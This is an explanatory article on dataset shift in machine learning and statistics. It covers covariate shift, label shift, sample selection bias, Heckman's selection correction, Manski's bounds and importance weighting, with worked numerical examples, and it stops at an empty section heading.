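# Covariate Shift and Sample Selection Bias: The Statistical Framing of Dataset Shift

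## What changes when new data differ from the training data?

Dataset shift is any difference between the probability distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is later used on. Most practical applications involve some shift. For example, engineers may build a spam filter on one year's email, but by the next year the spam looks different. Econometricians began studying one form of the problem in the 1970s, under the name sample selection bias. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira named another form covariate shift in 2000, and *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, grouped all the forms under the term dataset shift.

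### Inputs, labels and average loss

All of this work concerns supervised learning, in which a computer fits a predictive rule to examples with known answers. The input x is what the model receives about a case, usually a list of features such as a patient's age and temperature, or the pixels of a scan. Statisticians call the input a covariate. The label y is what the model should predict, such as whether the patient has a certain disease. The fitted model is a function f that turns an input into a prediction f(x).

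A loss function measures how far a prediction lies from the true label. For numerical labels a common choice is the squared difference, (y − f(x))². For categories it is often 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of f is its expected loss, the average over every case that could arise, with each case counted according to its probability:

R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))], with (x, y) drawn from P(x, y)

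Here P(x, y) is the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of input and label. Under the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the probability of an error. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) explain in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that nobody can compute the risk exactly, because that would take data on all possible patients. Practitioners instead choose, from a family of candidate functions, the one with the smallest average loss over the training examples.

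The procedure assumes that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the training cases. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 5% of patients under 60 and on 20% of older patients. If four in five training patients are under 60, the risk on the training distribution is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. In a hospital where three in ten patients are under 60, the same model errs on 15.5% of cases, although its accuracy within each age group has not changed.

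More data from the same source would only make the 8% estimate more precise. Developers usually check a model by measuring its error on a randomly held-out part of their data, but this has the same weakness, because that part has the same distribution as the rest. Even a second dataset from another team may have the same bias, Dockès and colleagues warn, since patients with severe symptoms may be hard to recruit everywhere. In the literature on shift, "test distribution" therefore means the distribution of cases in actual use, which a held-out part of the training data may not represent.

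### Two ways to split the joint distribution

Probability theory allows two factorisations of the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be split into P(x) P(y|x) or P(y) P(x|y). P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) gives the probability of each label for a given input. P(y) describes how common each label is, and P(x|y) gives the probability of each input for a given label. Both splits are always mathematically valid, but Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, choose between them according to whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In credit card fraud, they argue, the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so P(x) P(y|x) follows the order in which the data arise. In medical diagnosis, the disease produces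 the symptoms, so P(y) P(x|y) is the natural form.

Any of the four factors can change. P(x) changes when a hospital begins to serve an older population, and P(y) changes when a disease becomes more common. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2020) gives examples of changes in the conditional factors. If two health centres grade scans on different scales, the same image tends to receive different labels, so P(y|x) differs between the centres. If a disease appears differently in the anatomy of two populations, P(x|y) differs between the populations.

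A change in one factor generally changes the factors in the other split too. Suppose an infection causes fever in 80% of the people who have it, and 10% of everyone else has a fever. If one person in ten is infected, a person with a fever has a 47% chance of being infected. If one in a hundred is infected, the chance is about 7%. Fever is as common as before among both infected and uninfected people, so P(x|y) is unchanged, but the probability of infection given fever, P(y|x), has fallen by a factor of about six. When P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not, the change is called prior probability shift, or label shift.

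### Covariate shift and the smoking ban

With subscripts for training and test, dataset shift means that P_tr(x, y) ≠ P_te(x, y). Covariate shift is the special case in which the inputs change and the conditional distribution of the labels does not:

P_tr(x) ≠ P_te(x), while P_tr(y|x) = P_te(y|x)

Amos Storkey illustrates covariate shift with lung cancer in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Let x be a person's recent smoking habits and y whether the person has lung cancer in five years' time. A future cancer cannot have caused present habits, so it is reasonable to treat the habits as arising first, according to P(x), and the disease as following with probability P(y|x). Suppose a government then bans smoking in public and some people smoke less, which changes P(x). Storkey says the prediction for a new person with given habits should stay the same, because the habits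 of unconnected strangers do not affect the risk of someone whose own habits have not changed.

Suppose that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop the disease, and that the ban cuts the proportion of smokers from 40% to 20%. The risk within each group stays the same, but the overall rate of cancer drops from 4.6% to 2.8%, and the share of people with cancer who smoke drops from 87% to 71%. Both factors of the other split, P(y) and P(x|y), have changed, but a model that gives the right P(y|x) needs no correction.

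In a footnote, Storkey sets aside confounding, where another factor affects both smoking and cancer, and passive smoking. Passive smoking matters a good deal in this example because a bartender who has never smoked breathes less smoke at work after a ban. If x includes only the bartender's own habits, the risk at that value of x has fallen, and the shift is no longer a pure covariate shift. Including second-hand exposure in x would fix this. Whether an event counts as covariate shift therefore depends partly on which variables the inputs include.

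Evaluators usually have some labelled cases from the old population but only unlabelled ones from the new. Ulichney and Coston (2026) study this situation in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, and they list the equality of P(y|x) across the two populations among the assumptions that cannot be tested directly with such data. Comparing P(y|x) would require labels from both populations.

The assumption failed at the University of Michigan Hospital early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospital used a commercial model from Epic Systems to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but had to switch it off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a change in P(y|x).

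Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the same model across more hospitals. Between the third week before a health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the proportion of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. An alert depends only on the inputs, so the rise is evidence that P(x) changed. P(x) would have changed even if P(y|x) had not, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The counts don't show whether P(y|x) also changed, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. The evidence for a change in P(y|x) is the clinical account from Michigan.

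### Sample selection bias

Shift can also enter before anyone fits a model, through the way cases come to be in the sample. Let s be a selection variable that equals 1 when a case enters the training sample and 0 when it does not. The training distribution is then P(x, y | s=1), and the test distribution is P(x, y), the distribution in the whole population. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(x, y | s=1) = P(x, y) × P(s=1 | x, y) / P(s=1)

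Cases with a better than average chance of entry are over-represented in the sample, in proportion to that chance. Applied to cases that share the same input, the rule becomes

P(y | x, s=1) = r × P(y|x), where the fraction r is P(s=1 | x, y) / P(s=1 | x)

The fraction r determines whether a model can learn the correct conditional distribution from a selected sample. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) separates the cases by what selection depends on. If selection is independent of both x and y, the sample is random. If selection depends on x alone, r equals 1, so P(y|x) is the same in the sample as in the population, but P(x) generally differs, which is covariate shift. If selection depends on y alone, P(x|y) stays the same but P(y) changes, as happens when researchers recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers.

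Zadrozny holds that when selection depends on both x and y, a researcher cannot learn the right mapping from the sample without also having the variables that control selection, for rejected as well as selected cases. Econometricians usually assume this kind of selection, and the economist James Heckman devised a correction for it.

In another chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Matthias Hein gives the example of predicting income from a questionnaire that richer people are less likely to answer. Suppose half of the people with identical inputs have a high income. If 20% of the high earners and 60% of the others reply, high earners make up a quarter of the replies. A model that fits the replies perfectly will estimate the chance of a high income as 25%, although it is 50% in the population.

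Selection can distort P(y|x) even when samples are not selected on the label. Dockès and colleagues simulate estimating a tumour's volume from a CT image whose values rise with both the volume and the dose of a contrast agent. Discarding noisy images is selection on x, which preserves the association between image and volume. Selection changes this association if patients who received a low dose are less likely to enter the sample. For a given image value, a higher dose implies a smaller tumour, so the same image value goes with smaller tumours in the sample than in the population. This happens because the dose affects both the image and selection but is missing from x. For the same reason, Zadrozny advises including in the inputs every variable that affects selection, such as whatever doctors consider when they decide who gets a treatment, even if it has no direct effect on the outcome.

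Usage of the term "sample selection bias" varies. Storkey uses it only where selection depends on y, and classifies selection on x alone as covariate shift. Zadrozny uses it for selection on x alone. In the broad sense, sample selection bias is the distortion that arises whenever some cases are more likely than others to enter the sample, which covers both kinds of selection.

### Overlap, misspecified models and spurious features

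Overlap means that every input possible in the test distribution is also possible in the training distribution. As Dockès and colleagues point out, a heart failure dataset that contains only men does not meet this condition for a population of both sexes, and reweighting the men cannot make up for the absence of women. They also cite a 2017 contest to predict lung cancer diagnoses from CT scans. The scans all came from smokers without recent medical problems such as pneumonia, so even an accurate winning model might have mistaken signs of another disease for cancer in a more varied population.

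A model is misspecified when none of its candidate functions matches the true P(y|x). The standard illustration is a straight line fitted to a curve. If y = x² and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has slope 1, and if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, it has slope 3. The curve is the same in both cases, so the change in P(x) alone changes which line is best. In *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on covariate shift, Sugiyama and Kawanabe expect models in practice to be misspecified to some extent. They are therefore interested in importance weights, which give more influence to the training examples that resemble the test cases.

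A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data through an association that may not hold elsewhere. People usually photograph cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may rely on background colour and classify a cow on sand as a camel. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, note that statisticians use "spurious" differently, to mean non-causal. The brightness of the night, for example, could predict the tide well without causing it, because the moon's phase governs both. Bell and Wang find that machine learning researchers seldom rely on the causal definition and judge a correlation by other standards, including whether it generalises to new data.

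An association in the data is also distinct from a model's use of it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The definitions of dataset shift, covariate shift and sample selection bias refer to P(x, y), its factors and the selection variable, but not to the function f, so they don't specify which features a model uses. Bell and Wang observe that infinitely many functions can fit the same training set perfectly. For example, on a collection of images of cows in pastures and camels in deserts, a classifier that responds to the animal's shape can have exactly the same loss as one that responds to the grass.

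## How did econometricians correct samples that select themselves?

Surveys record the wages of women who have jobs, but they cannot record what other women would earn if they worked. Economists studying women's wages therefore had labels for only part of the population, and the women in that part had chosen to work. In 1974 Reuben Gronau, H. Gregg Lewis and James Heckman each published work on the resulting bias. Heckman (1977) then stated the problem in a general form in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*. *Econometrica* published the theory in 1979, and Heckman (1980) applied it to women's working hours in a book chapter of the same title.

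According to Heckman, most competent analysts already knew their samples could be selective, but they ran their regressions as usual and added a warning. The problem affected more than studies of women's wages. Union members are often people who would have earned less outside the union, so their wages are a poor guide to what a randomly chosen worker would gain by joining. Researchers also create selection, for example when they follow families over several years and keep only those that stay together.

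### Two equations and an omitted term

Heckman's model has one equation for the wage and another for the decision to work:

Y1 = X1β1 + U1

Y2 = X2β2 + U2

Y1 is the logarithm of the hourly wage a woman could earn. X1 contains measured inputs such as her schooling and work experience, and the coefficients β1 give the effect of each. The error U1 is everything else that affects her wage, such as unmeasured skills, and averages zero in the whole population.

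Y2 is the gap between the wage the market offers her and her reservation wage, the lowest wage for which she would take a job. She works if Y2 is above zero, and the data include her wage only if she works. X2 contains the measured influences on that decision, such as young children and her husband's wage, and U2 contains the unmeasured ones. The selection variable s therefore equals 1 when Y2 > 0, and Y1 is the label y.

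In the population, women with inputs X1 have an average log wage of X1β1. Among women who work, the average is

E(Y1 | X1, X2, Y2 > 0) = X1β1 + E(U1 | U2 > −X2β2)

Least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear equation, chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared errors. A researcher who applies it to working women alone leaves out the last term. Heckman recognised that the problem of missing labels had become one familiar to economists, the omission of a relevant explanatory variable. If the omitted term varies with schooling, for instance, the estimated coefficient on schooling includes part of its effect.

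Omitting the term does not bias the coefficients if U1 and U2 are independent, because the term is then zero. Selection then depends only on measured variables, and if X1 contains all of them, the result is covariate shift. If every woman has the same chance of working, the term is constant and its omission biases only the intercept. The problem is serious when an unmeasured cause, such as ambition, affects both a woman's wage and her decision to work. P(y|x) then differs between workers and the population, and reweighting workers by x cannot correct the difference.

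### The inverse Mills ratio

To calculate the omitted term, Heckman assumed that U1 and U2 have a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Only the sign of Y2 decides whether a woman works, so its scale is arbitrary and the variance of U2 can be 1. Let σ12 be the covariance of the two errors, and let z = X2β2 be a woman's participation index, which is higher for women who are more likely to work. Joint normality implies that

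U1 = σ12 U2 + V

where V has mean zero and is independent of U2. Since V has nothing to do with selection, its average among workers is still zero, so

E(U1 | U2 > −z) = σ12 E(U2 | U2 > −z)

The average on the right is the mean of a standard normal variable that exceeds −z. Write φ for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ for the probability to the left of a point. The mean is then the integral of uφ(u) from −z upwards, divided by the probability of exceeding −z, which is Φ(z). The derivative of φ(u) is −uφ(u), so the integral equals φ(−z), and the symmetry of the curve makes this the same as φ(z):

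E(U2 | U2 > −z) = φ(z) / Φ(z) = λ(z)

Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. It is large when few women of a given kind work, because the ones who do must have unusually strong unmeasured reasons. At z = −1, where 16% of women work, λ is 1.53. At z = 2, where 98% work, it is only 0.06, and the sample is close to a random one. The wage equation for working women becomes

Y1 = X1β1 + σ12 λ(z) + an error with mean zero

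### How selection creates and hides predictors

Heckman observed that a variable that does not belong in the wage equation can look statistically significant when a researcher fits the equation to a selected sample. His example was the presence of young children, which affects whether a woman works and therefore affects λ. A regression that omits λ may show a relationship between children and wages even if children have no causal effect on wages. Lower wages among working mothers would then not by themselves be evidence that employers discriminate against mothers or that mothers have less experience.

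The effect can be considerable. Suppose that children have no effect on what anyone could earn, that both errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that the participation index is 0 for mothers of young children and 1 for other women. Half of the mothers and 84% of the others then work. The inverse Mills ratio is 0.80 for mothers and 0.29 for the others, so the average error is 0.40 among working mothers and 0.14 among other working women. Working mothers therefore appear to earn about 0.26 standard deviations of U1 more than other working women. If that standard deviation is 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, the gap is about 11% of the wage. A larger sample would make this spurious gap more statistically significant without removing it.

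The direction of the gap depends on the sign of the correlation. At −0.5 instead of 0.5, working mothers appear to earn 0.26 less, the same pattern as in Heckman's example. Women who could earn more have more reason to work, but the correlation can still be negative because the decision depends on the market wage minus the reservation wage, so U2 includes the unmeasured part of both. If the traits that raise a woman's market wage raise the value of her time at home by even more, the women who work will tend to be those with lower potential wages. Heckman notes that working women need not be the more productive ones in the market, and that nobody can determine the sign of the bias without further assumptions about the errors.

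In this example motherhood is a spurious feature. It helps to predict wages among working women, and a model that used it would make smaller errors on a held-out part of the same sample. The model would fail on women without jobs. It would also fail on working women if childcare became so cheap that mothers were as likely to work as other women, because the two ratios would then be equal and the gap would vanish.

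Selection can also hide a real predictor. In *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, the sociologists Winship and Mare (1992) consider the effect of education on income in a sample that excludes incomes above $15,000, an example they take from US government experiments on income support. Highly educated people enter this sample only if something else has kept their income low, so education appears to raise income by less than it does. Winship and Mare also describe work by Charles Manski and David Wise on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Studies of students within colleges had found that SAT scores predicted graduation poorly. Manski and Wise modelled graduation together with the earlier stages of applying, gaining admission and enrolling, and found that SAT scores were a strong predictor.

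### The two-step estimator

Nobody observes λ, but a researcher can estimate it if the data include the X2 variables for women who do not work. The researcher first fits a probit model to all the women in the survey. This model gives the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a woman works, as Φ(X2β2). The fitted coefficients give an index z, and from it a value of λ, for each woman. The researcher then runs least squares on the working women with λ as an additional input. The coefficient on λ estimates σ12, so a researcher can test for selection bias by testing whether this coefficient differs from zero. The usual standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the coefficients, are wrong if σ12 is not zero, because λ is an estimate. Heckman derived a formula for the correct standard errors.

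If the data cover only workers, the researcher cannot fit the first step and needs outside information on the probability of working.

The main alternative to the two-step method was maximum likelihood, which estimates both equations at once by finding the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. It uses the data more efficiently but was expensive on the computers of the time. For one set of estimates in 1976, Heckman paid $700 for maximum likelihood and $15 for the two-step method.

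### What Heckman found

The first results were mixed. In 1976 Heckman applied the two-step method to 2,253 married white women aged 30 to 44 from the US National Longitudinal Survey, 701 of whom worked. In the wage equation, the coefficient on λ was not significant, and each additional year of schooling was associated with a wage about 7% higher whether or not the equation included λ. Gronau, by contrast, had found significant selection bias in women's wages. In Heckman's equation for annual hours of work, the coefficient on λ was significant but negative, although the economic model required it to be positive.

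The 1977 paper used a revised sample of 1,735 women from the same survey, 812 of whom had worked in 1966, and a different measure of hours. In the first step, each child under six lowered the participation index by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50% chance of working to 31%. Wages had inspired the method, but the correction hardly changed the wage estimates in these data. The evidence of selection bias in wages was again marginal, and Heckman judged the ordinary wage equation, without λ, to be the best.

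The results for hours of work were different. The table below shows the estimated change in a working woman's annual hours. Its last column combines the effect on an individual woman with the change in the mix of women who work, evaluated at the sample average.

| Change | Without λ | With λ | With λ, including changes in who works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more child under six | −141 | −925 | −207 |
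| Husband earns $1 an hour more | −17 | −275 | −33 |
| One more year of education | +11 | +120 | +12 |

Heckman attributes the difference to the women who stop working. An additional child greatly reduces the hours of a mother who keeps her job, but mothers who keep their jobs after another child tend to be those most inclined to work. Average hours among working women therefore fall by much less than the hours of any one of them. Ordinary regression gives roughly this smaller figure, which shows how average hours differ between groups of working women but not how a particular woman would respond. Cook, Lee and Newberger similarly call sample selection a problem of bias, not of generalising to a wider population. The uncorrected coefficient misstates the effect even for the people in the sample.

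The corrected figures are open to doubt. They imply that a 1% rise in a woman's wage would increase her hours by about 4.5%, which Heckman thought seemed unduly large. They also depend on how the model treats work experience. The unmeasured factors that led some women to work more in the past may still affect their hours, so experience may not be independent of U2. Heckman therefore replaced each woman's actual experience with a value predicted from other variables, such as her husband's age and education. The coefficient on λ was 2,401 and significant with predicted experience, but −202 and insignificant with actual experience. A statistical test supported using predicted experience, but a researcher who used actual experience would have concluded that hours showed no selection bias.

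### A variable that affects selection only

The two-step method works best when some variable affects whether a case enters the sample but does not directly affect the label. In the example of mothers' wages, λ takes one value for all mothers and another for all other women, so it carries exactly the same information as motherhood. If the wage equation contains both, econometricians cannot use least squares to tell whether working mothers earn more because of selection or because of a direct effect of children.

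Suppose that having a high-earning husband lowers the participation index by 0.5 but has no effect on the wage a woman could earn. Among mothers, λ is 1.14 for those with high-earning husbands and 0.80 for the rest. With a correlation of 0.5, working mothers with high-earning husbands earn 0.17 more on average than other working mothers. That difference can only come from selection, and dividing it by the difference in λ, 0.34, gives 0.5 for σ12. The researcher can then subtract 0.5λ from the average wage of each group, and the apparent effect of motherhood disappears.

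The calculation depends on the assumption that a husband's wage is unrelated to U1. If well-paid men tend to marry women who could also earn well, that assumption is false and the estimate of σ12 is wrong. The assumption cannot be tested with the wage data, because they come only from the selected women. Heckman left children, family assets and the husband's wage out of his wage equation, which meant assuming that all three affected selection but had no direct effect on wages. A study of discrimination against mothers would want to test whether children directly affect wages, so it would have to rely on the other two variables.

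The manual for the *heckman* command in Stata, a standard statistical package, recommends including at least one variable in the selection equation that is not in the outcome equation. The method will still run without one, because λ is a curved function of the index z and so is not an exact linear combination of the other inputs. Winship and Mare object that researchers can seldom justify the shape of this curve on substantive grounds.

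The curve is also nearly straight over much of its range. At five evenly spaced values of z from −1 to 1, the correlation between z and λ is −0.995. When two inputs are this strongly correlated, a condition called collinearity, least squares can't estimate their separate effects precisely. Here the standard errors are almost ten times as large as they would be if z and λ were uncorrelated.

When collinearity is a problem, correcting for selection can give worse estimates than not correcting at all. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed Monte Carlo studies, in which researchers generate artificial data with known coefficients and check how closely each method recovers them. Puhani recommends checking for collinearity before choosing a method. If there is no collinearity problem, maximum likelihood performs best and the two-step method gives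 reasonable results. Otherwise, ordinary least squares on the selected sample is the most robust of the simple methods. Its estimates are still biased, but they can be closer to the truth than unbiased estimates that vary much more from sample to sample.

Collinearity also weakens the test for selection bias. Yamagata, in *On Testing Sample Selection Bias under the Multicollinearity Problem*, found that the standard test on λ then rarely gives a false positive but has very little power to detect real bias. An insignificant coefficient on λ is therefore weak evidence that there is no selection bias, unless the researcher has ruled out collinearity. A test based on maximum likelihood remained powerful, but Yamagata and Orme (2005), in an article of the same title, report that maximum likelihood can falsely indicate severe selection bias when the errors are not normal.

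Leung and Yu (2000) argue in *Collinearity and two-step estimation of sample selection models* that the critics held several serious misconceptions about where the collinearity comes from, and they propose remedies. The subject was still open in July 2026, when Honny and Chung returned to the question of how to diagnose the collinearity in *Beyond Condition Numbers*.

### Normal errors and a comparison with experiments

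The formula for λ assumes that the errors are normally distributed. If they follow some other distribution, λ is the wrong function of the index, and adding it to the wage equation may leave some of the bias or introduce new bias. Winship and Mare review several attempts to measure the resulting bias, mostly in a simpler model where the label alone decides selection, as with the income ceiling. Arthur Goldberger found that assuming normality can substantially bias an estimate of a population mean, even if the true distribution looks much like a normal one. The corrected estimate may then be worse than the plain average of the selected sample.

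The bias from mistakenly assuming normality depends heavily on the share of missing labels. Abbas Arabmazar and Peter Schmidt found that the bias was minimal when 75% of the labels were present. With 50% present, it was substantial if the data contained nothing about the excluded cases, but not if their inputs were available. Below 50%, it was substantial in almost every case. Only 47% of the women in Heckman's 1977 sample worked. However, Arabmazar and Schmidt studied a simpler model than Heckman's, so their results may not carry over exactly.

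Artificial data can show what happens when an assumption fails, but not how often it fails in practice, so Winship and Mare turn to Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of job training. Estimating the effect of training involves the same difficulty, because people choose whether to take part and nobody observes what participants would have earned without it. LaLonde compared the results of an experiment that assigned people to training at random with the estimates that econometric methods produced from non-experimental data.

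Heckman-type estimates came closer to the experimental results than ordinary least squares did, but they often still differed substantially from those results and tended to change with the choice of variables in the selection equation. Because the samples were small and the standard errors large, Winship and Mare do not regard the comparison as definitive. It suggests that modelling selection is better on average than ignoring it, but a researcher with only non-experimental data cannot tell from it whether a particular estimate is accurate.

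### Doing without the normal curve

One response kept Heckman's two equations but dropped the assumption that the errors are normally distributed. James Powell's method compares pairs of people in the sample who had the same estimated chance of entering it. If the omitted term depends only on that chance, it is the same for both people whatever its formula, and it cancels when the researcher subtracts one wage from the other. The differences in wages then reflect differences in schooling and the other inputs. Exact matches are rare, so the method uses all pairs and gives more weight to close ones. It cannot recover the intercept, which is a serious limitation when the researcher wants to know an average level, such as how much trainees earn compared with everyone else.

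Several teams tried such methods on the same data on married women's hours of work, so their results are comparable. Winship and Mare report that when the teams kept the probit first step and relaxed only the shape of λ, the estimates were similar to Heckman's and slightly less precise. When they dropped the distributional assumptions from both steps, some coefficients changed markedly, and the standard errors grew so large that the data were consistent with a very wide range of results. The first set of estimates gives mild support to the normality assumption in these data, but the second was too imprecise to confirm it.

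Researchers who observe the same people repeatedly can also correct for selection caused by a fixed, unmeasured trait, such as a lasting taste for work. They subtract each person's average over time from each of that person's observations, which removes the trait's effect. This does not help if the cause changes from year to year, as an illness might.

Charles Manski took a more radical approach and asked what the data imply with no assumption about selection at all. For people with inputs x, the population average is a mixture of two groups:

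E(y|x) = E(y | x, s=1) P(s=1|x) + E(y | x, s=0) P(s=0|x)

The data supply everything except E(y | x, s=0), the average label of people outside the sample. If y is a yes-or-no label, that average must lie between 0 and 1. Substituting 0 and 1 gives the lowest and highest possible values of E(y|x), now known as Manski's bounds.

In Hein's example of the income questionnaire, 40% of people reply, and a quarter of the replies come from high earners. If no nonrespondents are high earners, the share in the population is 0.4 × 25% = 10%. If all of them are, it is 10% + 60% = 70%. These bounds contain both the true share of 50% and the misleading 25%. The width of the interval always equals the share of missing labels, so collecting more replies at the same response rate would not narrow it.

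Bounds on the effect of a feature are wider still, because both groups have missing labels. In the example of mothers' wages with a correlation of 0.5, suppose the label is whether a woman could earn more than the population average. The true share is 50% in both groups, but among working women it is 67% for mothers and 56% for others. The bounds on the true share are 33% to 83% for mothers and 47% to 63% for other women. Mothers could therefore be anywhere from about 30 percentage points less likely to about 36 points more likely than other women to have a potential wage above the average.

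Additional assumptions narrow the range. Winship and Mare advise researchers to state their assumptions and present results from several methods. In this example, a researcher might assume that women without jobs are no more likely than working women in the same group to have a high potential wage. The upper bounds then fall to the observed 67% and 56%, and the possible difference between mothers and other women shrinks to about 20 points in either direction. Heckman's method would give a single estimate, but it requires assuming that the errors are normal and that some variable affects only selection.

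## How does weighting training examples correct for changed inputs?

Heckman's correction deals with unmeasured causes that affect both selection and the label. When selection depends only on measured inputs, researchers can use a simpler correction that gives extra weight to the kinds of cases underrepresented in the sample.

### Survey weights and choice-based samples

Survey statisticians used such weights long before machine learning researchers did. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed an estimator of a population total for samples in which some members of the population are more likely to be selected than others. It divides each sampled value by that member's probability of selection and adds up the results. If a survey samples one rural household in 100 and one urban household in 1,000, each rural household in the sample stands for 100 households and each urban one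 for 1,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the true total.

In 1977 Charles Manski and Steven Lerman used weights to fit a model to choice-based samples, in which researchers select people according to the choice that the model should predict. For a study of travel to work, for example, it is cheaper to interview people at bus stops and car parks than to visit random homes. Manski and Lerman's method weights each person's contribution to the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed choices. The weight is the population share of that person's choice divided by its share in the sample. If 10% of commuters take the bus and 90% drive, but each group makes up half of the sample, bus passengers get a weight of 0.2 and drivers a weight of 1.8.

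In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Hidetoshi Shimodaira considered weights that depend on the input rather than the label. The weight is the input's density in the population divided by its density in the observed data. Shimodaira pointed out that survey statisticians already used this method under the name pseudo-maximum likelihood.

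Shimodaira later explained that he had thought of the term "covariate shift" for the paper's title, and that it was only a special form of the selection bias statisticians had long known about. He did not regard the weighting as his main contribution. The paper focused on a criterion for deciding how strongly to weight, and on an extension to Bayesian prediction. The work was some years old when the paper was published. *LSIC HOME PAGE*, the download page for his programs, dates their first version to December 1997.

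### The weighting identity

The diagnostic model described at the start errs on 5% of patients under 60 and 20% of older ones, and the share under 60 is 80% in training but 30% at the new hospital. Younger patients therefore get a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and older patients a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. The weighted error on the training distribution is

0.8 × 0.375 × 5% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 20% = 15.5%

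which is exactly the error rate at the new hospital, although the calculation uses no labels from there.

The general rule has the same form. Let p_tr(x) and p_te(x) be the training and test densities of an input, or its probabilities if x takes separate values. The importance weight is

w(x) = p_te(x) / p_tr(x)

For any fixed model f and any loss L, the expected weighted loss on the training distribution is a sum over all combinations of x and y, or an integral if they are continuous:

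E_tr[w(x) L(y, f(x))]

= Σ p_tr(x) P_tr(y|x) × [p_te(x) / p_tr(x)] × L(y, f(x))

= Σ p_te(x) P_tr(y|x) L(y, f(x))

= Σ p_te(x) P_te(y|x) L(y, f(x))

= E_te[L(y, f(x))]

The step to the third line cancels p_tr(x), which requires p_tr(x) to be above zero wherever p_te(x) is, a condition called overlap. The step to the fourth line replaces P_tr(y|x) with P_te(y|x), which requires the conditional distribution to be unchanged.

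Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, derive the same result from the ratio of the test joint distribution to the training joint distribution. This ratio is the product of p_te(x) / p_tr(x) and P_te(y|x) / P_tr(y|x), and under covariate shift the second factor equals 1. If P(y|x) has changed, weighting by x alone gives the loss for a population with the new inputs but the old relationship between inputs and labels. For instance, reweighting a hospital's earlier patients to resemble those of April 2020 would have kept the old relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

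If overlap fails, the weighted loss omits the test loss from inputs that never occur in training. Feng and Tian describe infinite ratios as a problem with no general solution. Inputs that occur only in training are harmless because they get a weight of zero.

In practice, researchers replace the expectation with an average over the n training examples and choose the model that minimises

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

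They need the weights to do this. The two densities are usually unknown, but researchers can estimate their ratio from unlabelled test inputs.

### A straight line through three points

Suppose x can be 0, 1 or 2 and y is always x². A researcher fits a straight line by least squares, so the model is misspecified. High inputs are rare in training and common in the test distribution. The last two columns show the line's prediction at each point, given unlimited training data.

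| x | y | Training probability | Test probability | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 3.05 | 3.79 |

The unweighted line has a slope of 1.63, and the weighted line has a slope of 2.37. On the test distribution, the mean squared error is 0.49 for the unweighted line and 0.19 for the weighted one. On the training distribution, the two errors are reversed. No straight line passes through all three points, so the weights only move the largest errors from x = 2, which accounts for 45% of test cases, to x = 0, which accounts for 10%.

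*Simulator Calibration under Covariate Shift with Kernels* (Kisamori, Kanagawa and Yamazaki, 2018) describes a practical case of the same kind. A factory uses a simulator to predict how long it will take to make a given number of products in a day. Most of the training data come from a trial period with fewer than 110 products a day, but the factory will use the simulator for mass production, when it makes more than 110. At that volume, workers and machines are overloaded and production time rises sharply, which the simulator does not model. Calibrated without weights, the simulator fits the trial period but predicts mass production times poorly. Kisamori and colleagues used a method based on importance weights and obtained predictions that fit the data above 110 well.

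Their correction was possible because the trial data included some days with more than 110 products. Kisamori and colleagues also give climate simulation as an example of covariate shift. The input is time, the training data are past temperatures, and the test distribution is the future. The training and test distributions share no inputs, so the weighting identity does not apply.

Even where overlap holds, the weights make the result depend on fewer examples. In a training sample of 100 from the three-point distribution, about ten examples have x = 2, and those ten carry 45% of the total weight. Statisticians often express the loss as an effective sample size:

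n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The average weight on the training distribution is always 1, so in a large sample n_eff is about n / E_tr[w²]. For the three points, E_tr[w²] = 0.45 × 0.22² + 0.45 × 1² + 0.10 × 4.5² ≈ 2.5, so the effective sample size is about 40% of the actual one. A weighted average of 100 equally noisy labels is therefore about as precise as an ordinary average of 40, though for a fitted line this figure is only a guide.

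### Correct and misspecified models

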